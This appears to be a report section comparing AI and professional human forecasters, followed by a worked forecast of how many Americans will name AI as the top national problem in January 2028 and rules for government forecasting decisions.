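Metaculus compares teams of its ten best bots with ten professional human forecasters. In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20. On yes-or-no questions the score is

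$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}$$

A 20-point gap means that when the professionals assigned a 50% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically assigned about 41%. With a gap of 0.26 points, the bots would have assigned 49.9%.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the ForecastBench result because the superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and they worked largely alone, with little chance to update. The Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute behind ForecastBench also concedes that the comparison gets less reliable with time.

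Good Judgment also suspects the systems of copying. When an older model, GPT-4.5, had access to prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains why this makes comparing a model with a market circular. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so its result is probably the better evidence that AI has caught up.

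It has caught up on a particular kind of question, though. A typical question in Metaculus's spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and years of past delivery data help answer it. In the first weeks of a technological shock, there may be no comparable data and no market price to copy.

News can make the models' forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models' skill varied a lot with the type of question, and that adding news articles lowered their accuracy on some topics, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. Newer models may handle this better, but just after a shock, most of the available information is about rumours and recent events.

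*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) adds that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Any forecast of society's response that relies on forecasters' views of AI may share this error.

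The main practical advantage of AI forecasters is their lower cost. A team of superforecasters charges thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander points out, while an AI system can answer at once. A government could use one to rerun the same forecast every month, or under a hundred different assumptions.

### A worked forecast of concern about AI

Suppose a government office wants to know what percentage of Americans will name AI or other advances in technology as the country's top problem in January 2028. Forecasters who answered a similar question for 2025 expected far too large a rise, so it makes sense to start from recent poll results. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts the share at 1% in August and September 2026, and at under 0.5% in four of the five months before. A no-change forecast is therefore about 1%.

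The share rose from 0.45% in 2024 to 0.625% at the end of 2025. At that rate, it would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point in the 16 months from September 2026 to January 2028.

Rounding up to 1.5% allows for worries that people have but don't yet rank first. The share of U.S. workers who fear that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*), and 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

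So far this is extrapolation, and it ignores the chance that some event will make AI a central national issue. Public concern can rise very quickly. Gallup found that under 0.5% of Americans named war in the Middle East as the country's top problem in February 2026, and 8% did in April. The February poll ended 12 days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to FOX 13 News' *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*.

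There are two ways to estimate how often this happens, and they give quite different answers. One is to look at other minor issues. In March 2026 Gallup's list had 28 other problems that no more than 1% of Americans named, such as taxes, guns and infrastructure. None of them rose above 3% by September. Adding the war makes one large jump among 29 issues in about seven months. If that rate held for 16 months, the chance of a jump for any one issue would be

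$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{29}\right)^{16/7} \approx 8\%$$

The other way is to look at a major issue. Gallup has a combined figure for all economic problems going back to 2001. In four of the 19 consecutive 16-month periods in that record, or 21%, the share rose by at least 14 points. A 14-point rise would take AI from 1% to 15%.

| Period | Share at start | Share at end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2002 to September 2003 | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
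| September 2007 to January 2009 | 25% | 79% | 54 points |
| May 2010 to September 2011 | 59% | 76% | 17 points |
| January 2021 to May 2022 | 9% | 37% | 28 points |

Neither comparison fits AI well. Most minor issues stay minor because little about them is changing, while AI is changing fast and already worries many people. The economic figure adds together about ten problems, so it can gain 14 points much more easily than one new issue can. A 20% chance of a jump is near the top of the reasonable range, and choosing it takes judgement as well as arithmetic.

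The forecast is then a mixture of two cases: an 80% chance that the share stays around 1.5%, and a 20% chance that it jumps to about 15%. The average is

$$0.8 \times 1.5\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 4.2\%$$

The median stays near 1.5% because most of the probability lies around that value. If the chance of a jump doubled from 20% to 40%, the average would rise to 6.9% but the median would hardly move. The median would stay low until the chance of a jump passed 50%.

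An official who saw only the median forecast of 1.5% would probably do nothing. But if the figure had reached 15%, AI would have been the second most common answer in September 2026, behind poor government at 30% and just ahead of inflation at 13%. Planners need to know about that case, and the median leaves it out. The average of 4.2% isn't much better on its own, because it falls between the two cases. The office should ask for both cases and the probability of each.

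The usual way of scoring forecasts of quantities makes the problem worse. Under scores based on absolute error, such as MASE, forecasters do best on average by reporting the median. In this example, reporting 1.5% gives an expected error of 2.7 points, while reporting 4.2% gives 4.3 points. A forecaster who wants a good score will therefore report 1.5%, which leaves out the jump even if they believe it has a one-in-five chance of happening.

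The collective estimate on Metaculus for the same question fell from 19.3% in October 2025 to 11.7% by July 2026. For this mixture to average 11.7%, the chance of a jump would have to be 76%. That seems much too high given how rarely other issues have jumped, though some Metaculus forecasters may expect a gradual rise.

The forecast could also go below 20%, because the question is about a single month and concern often fades. Concern about immigration doubled from 10% to 20% in one month the previous winter and was back at 11% by April. Concern about war in the Middle East halved between April and May. Concern from an AI scare in spring 2027 might have faded completely by the following January.

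### Working rules

Forecasters should write down the baseline before anyone starts to argue. If the people who forecast AI's salience for 2025 had done this, each would have needed a reason to move away from the baseline of 0.45%. Metaculus instructs its own bots, in their standard prompt, to describe the outcome if nothing changes and then give a probability. This suits the questions, since about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in its spring tournament ended in "no", but Metaculus didn't test that part of the prompt separately.

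The next step is to make the forecast conditional on something the office can watch. Suppose there is a 15% chance that unemployment passes 7% by late 2027. If it does, there is a 60% chance of a jump in concern about AI, and if it doesn't, a 13% chance. The overall chance is

$$0.15 \times 0.60 + 0.85 \times 0.13 \approx 20\%$$

The forecast is still 20%, but the office now knows what would change it. If unemployment passes 7%, the office can raise the forecast to 60% without another round of meetings. From 2022 to 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to build larger sets of such linked questions, which it calls "conditional trees", about risks from AI.

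However, a conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a condition is met, not what the condition will cause. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may still be bad a year later, but the party's victory didn't cause that. Unemployment could rise in an ordinary recession, and then people would probably blame the economy instead of AI. A better condition would specify why the jobs disappeared.

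Asking about direction and size separately also helps, since different people may be good at each. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, ordinary online workers could rank the options but not predict the scores. An adviser who knows that a compensation scheme will calm taxi drivers may have no idea how many will stop protesting. Forecasters tend to exaggerate effects, so the office should usually reduce an expert's estimate of size unless past data support it. Experts also failed to predict the direction of the effect in the lost-wallet study, so the office should test direction too when a small trial is cheap.

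Pooling forecasts nearly always helps, and a few forecasters provide most of the benefit. Suppose the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five forecasts cuts the variance of the error to 60% of one forecaster's, and averaging a hundred cuts it only to 50.5%. Adding weak forecasters can make the result worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 Metaculus bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the best ten almost matched them. Adding different kinds of forecaster helps more than adding more of the same kind. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for instance, found that combining an AI system's forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. The office should still look at the individual forecasts, because a median can hide a minority who expect a jump.

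Finally, the office should replace its forecast as soon as the first measurements arrive after a shock, as the pandemic tournaments suggest. Headlines are a poor substitute for measurements. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders shifted towards expecting no further rises in American interest rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the central bank had given no sign that it would stop raising rates, and they were right. The company chose this example itself, but the advice seems sound. After an AI scare, the office should move its forecast part of the way in response to one dramatic poll, then use a second poll a month later to see whether the concern has lasted.

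### When to stop forecasting

More forecasting is a waste of money once no plausible answer would change the decision. Suppose it costs $1 million to prepare for a surge of public concern, and the surge would cost an unprepared government an extra $10 million. If $p$ is the chance of a surge, $C$ the cost of preparing and $L$ the loss that preparation avoids, preparing pays when

$$p > \frac{C}{L} = 10\%$$

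The two estimates from Gallup's data, 8% and 21%, lie on either side of the 10% threshold, so a better forecast would be worth having. If preparing cost only $300,000, the threshold would be 3%. Both estimates are well above that, so the office should prepare without further debate about the odds.

Sometimes nobody can name the event to forecast. Few people in 2025 would have thought to ask whether the government would use export controls to take an AI model off the market. In such cases it is better to look for steps that would be useful in several futures. A labour ministry that can't tell whether AI will displace office workers in 2028, in 2035 or not at all can still arrange to get payroll data every month. It can also draft a retraining scheme now and decide what level of job losses would trigger it.

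A trigger based on polls has to allow for sampling noise, so a rise in concern about AI from 1% to 2% shouldn't be enough to set it off. A sensible trigger might be concern reaching 5% in two polls in a row.

### Objections from the four views

Someone who holds the extrapolation view would have a serious objection to the 20% chance of a jump. Minor issues on Gallup's list suggest 8%, and the argument for a higher number relies on the kind of causal reasoning that misled forecasters in 2025. Using 8% lowers the average forecast to about 2.6%, though preparing would still make sense if it took few resources.

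Tetlock and Mellers would probably object more to one person choosing the number than to the number itself. They would want several people with good forecasting records to estimate the chance of a jump independently, and would score them afterwards. That would be an improvement, but jumps are so rare that forecasters would have to make predictions about dozens of issues before anyone could tell who was good at predicting jumps.

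A follower of Pool would instead start by asking what AI makes cheap and who loses from that. This might have pointed to people who live near data centres, whose opposition barely shows up in a national poll about the top problem. That is a good reason to add questions about local votes and electricity bills, but a weaker reason to change the 20%, because similar reasoning about lost jobs produced some of the least accurate forecasts for 2025.

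The limits view may well be right that past jumps in concern about wars and recessions are weak evidence about AI, because each had its own chance causes, and that "20%" looks more exact than it is. The office still has to decide whether to spend the $1 million, and saving the money makes sense only if the chance of a surge is below 10%.
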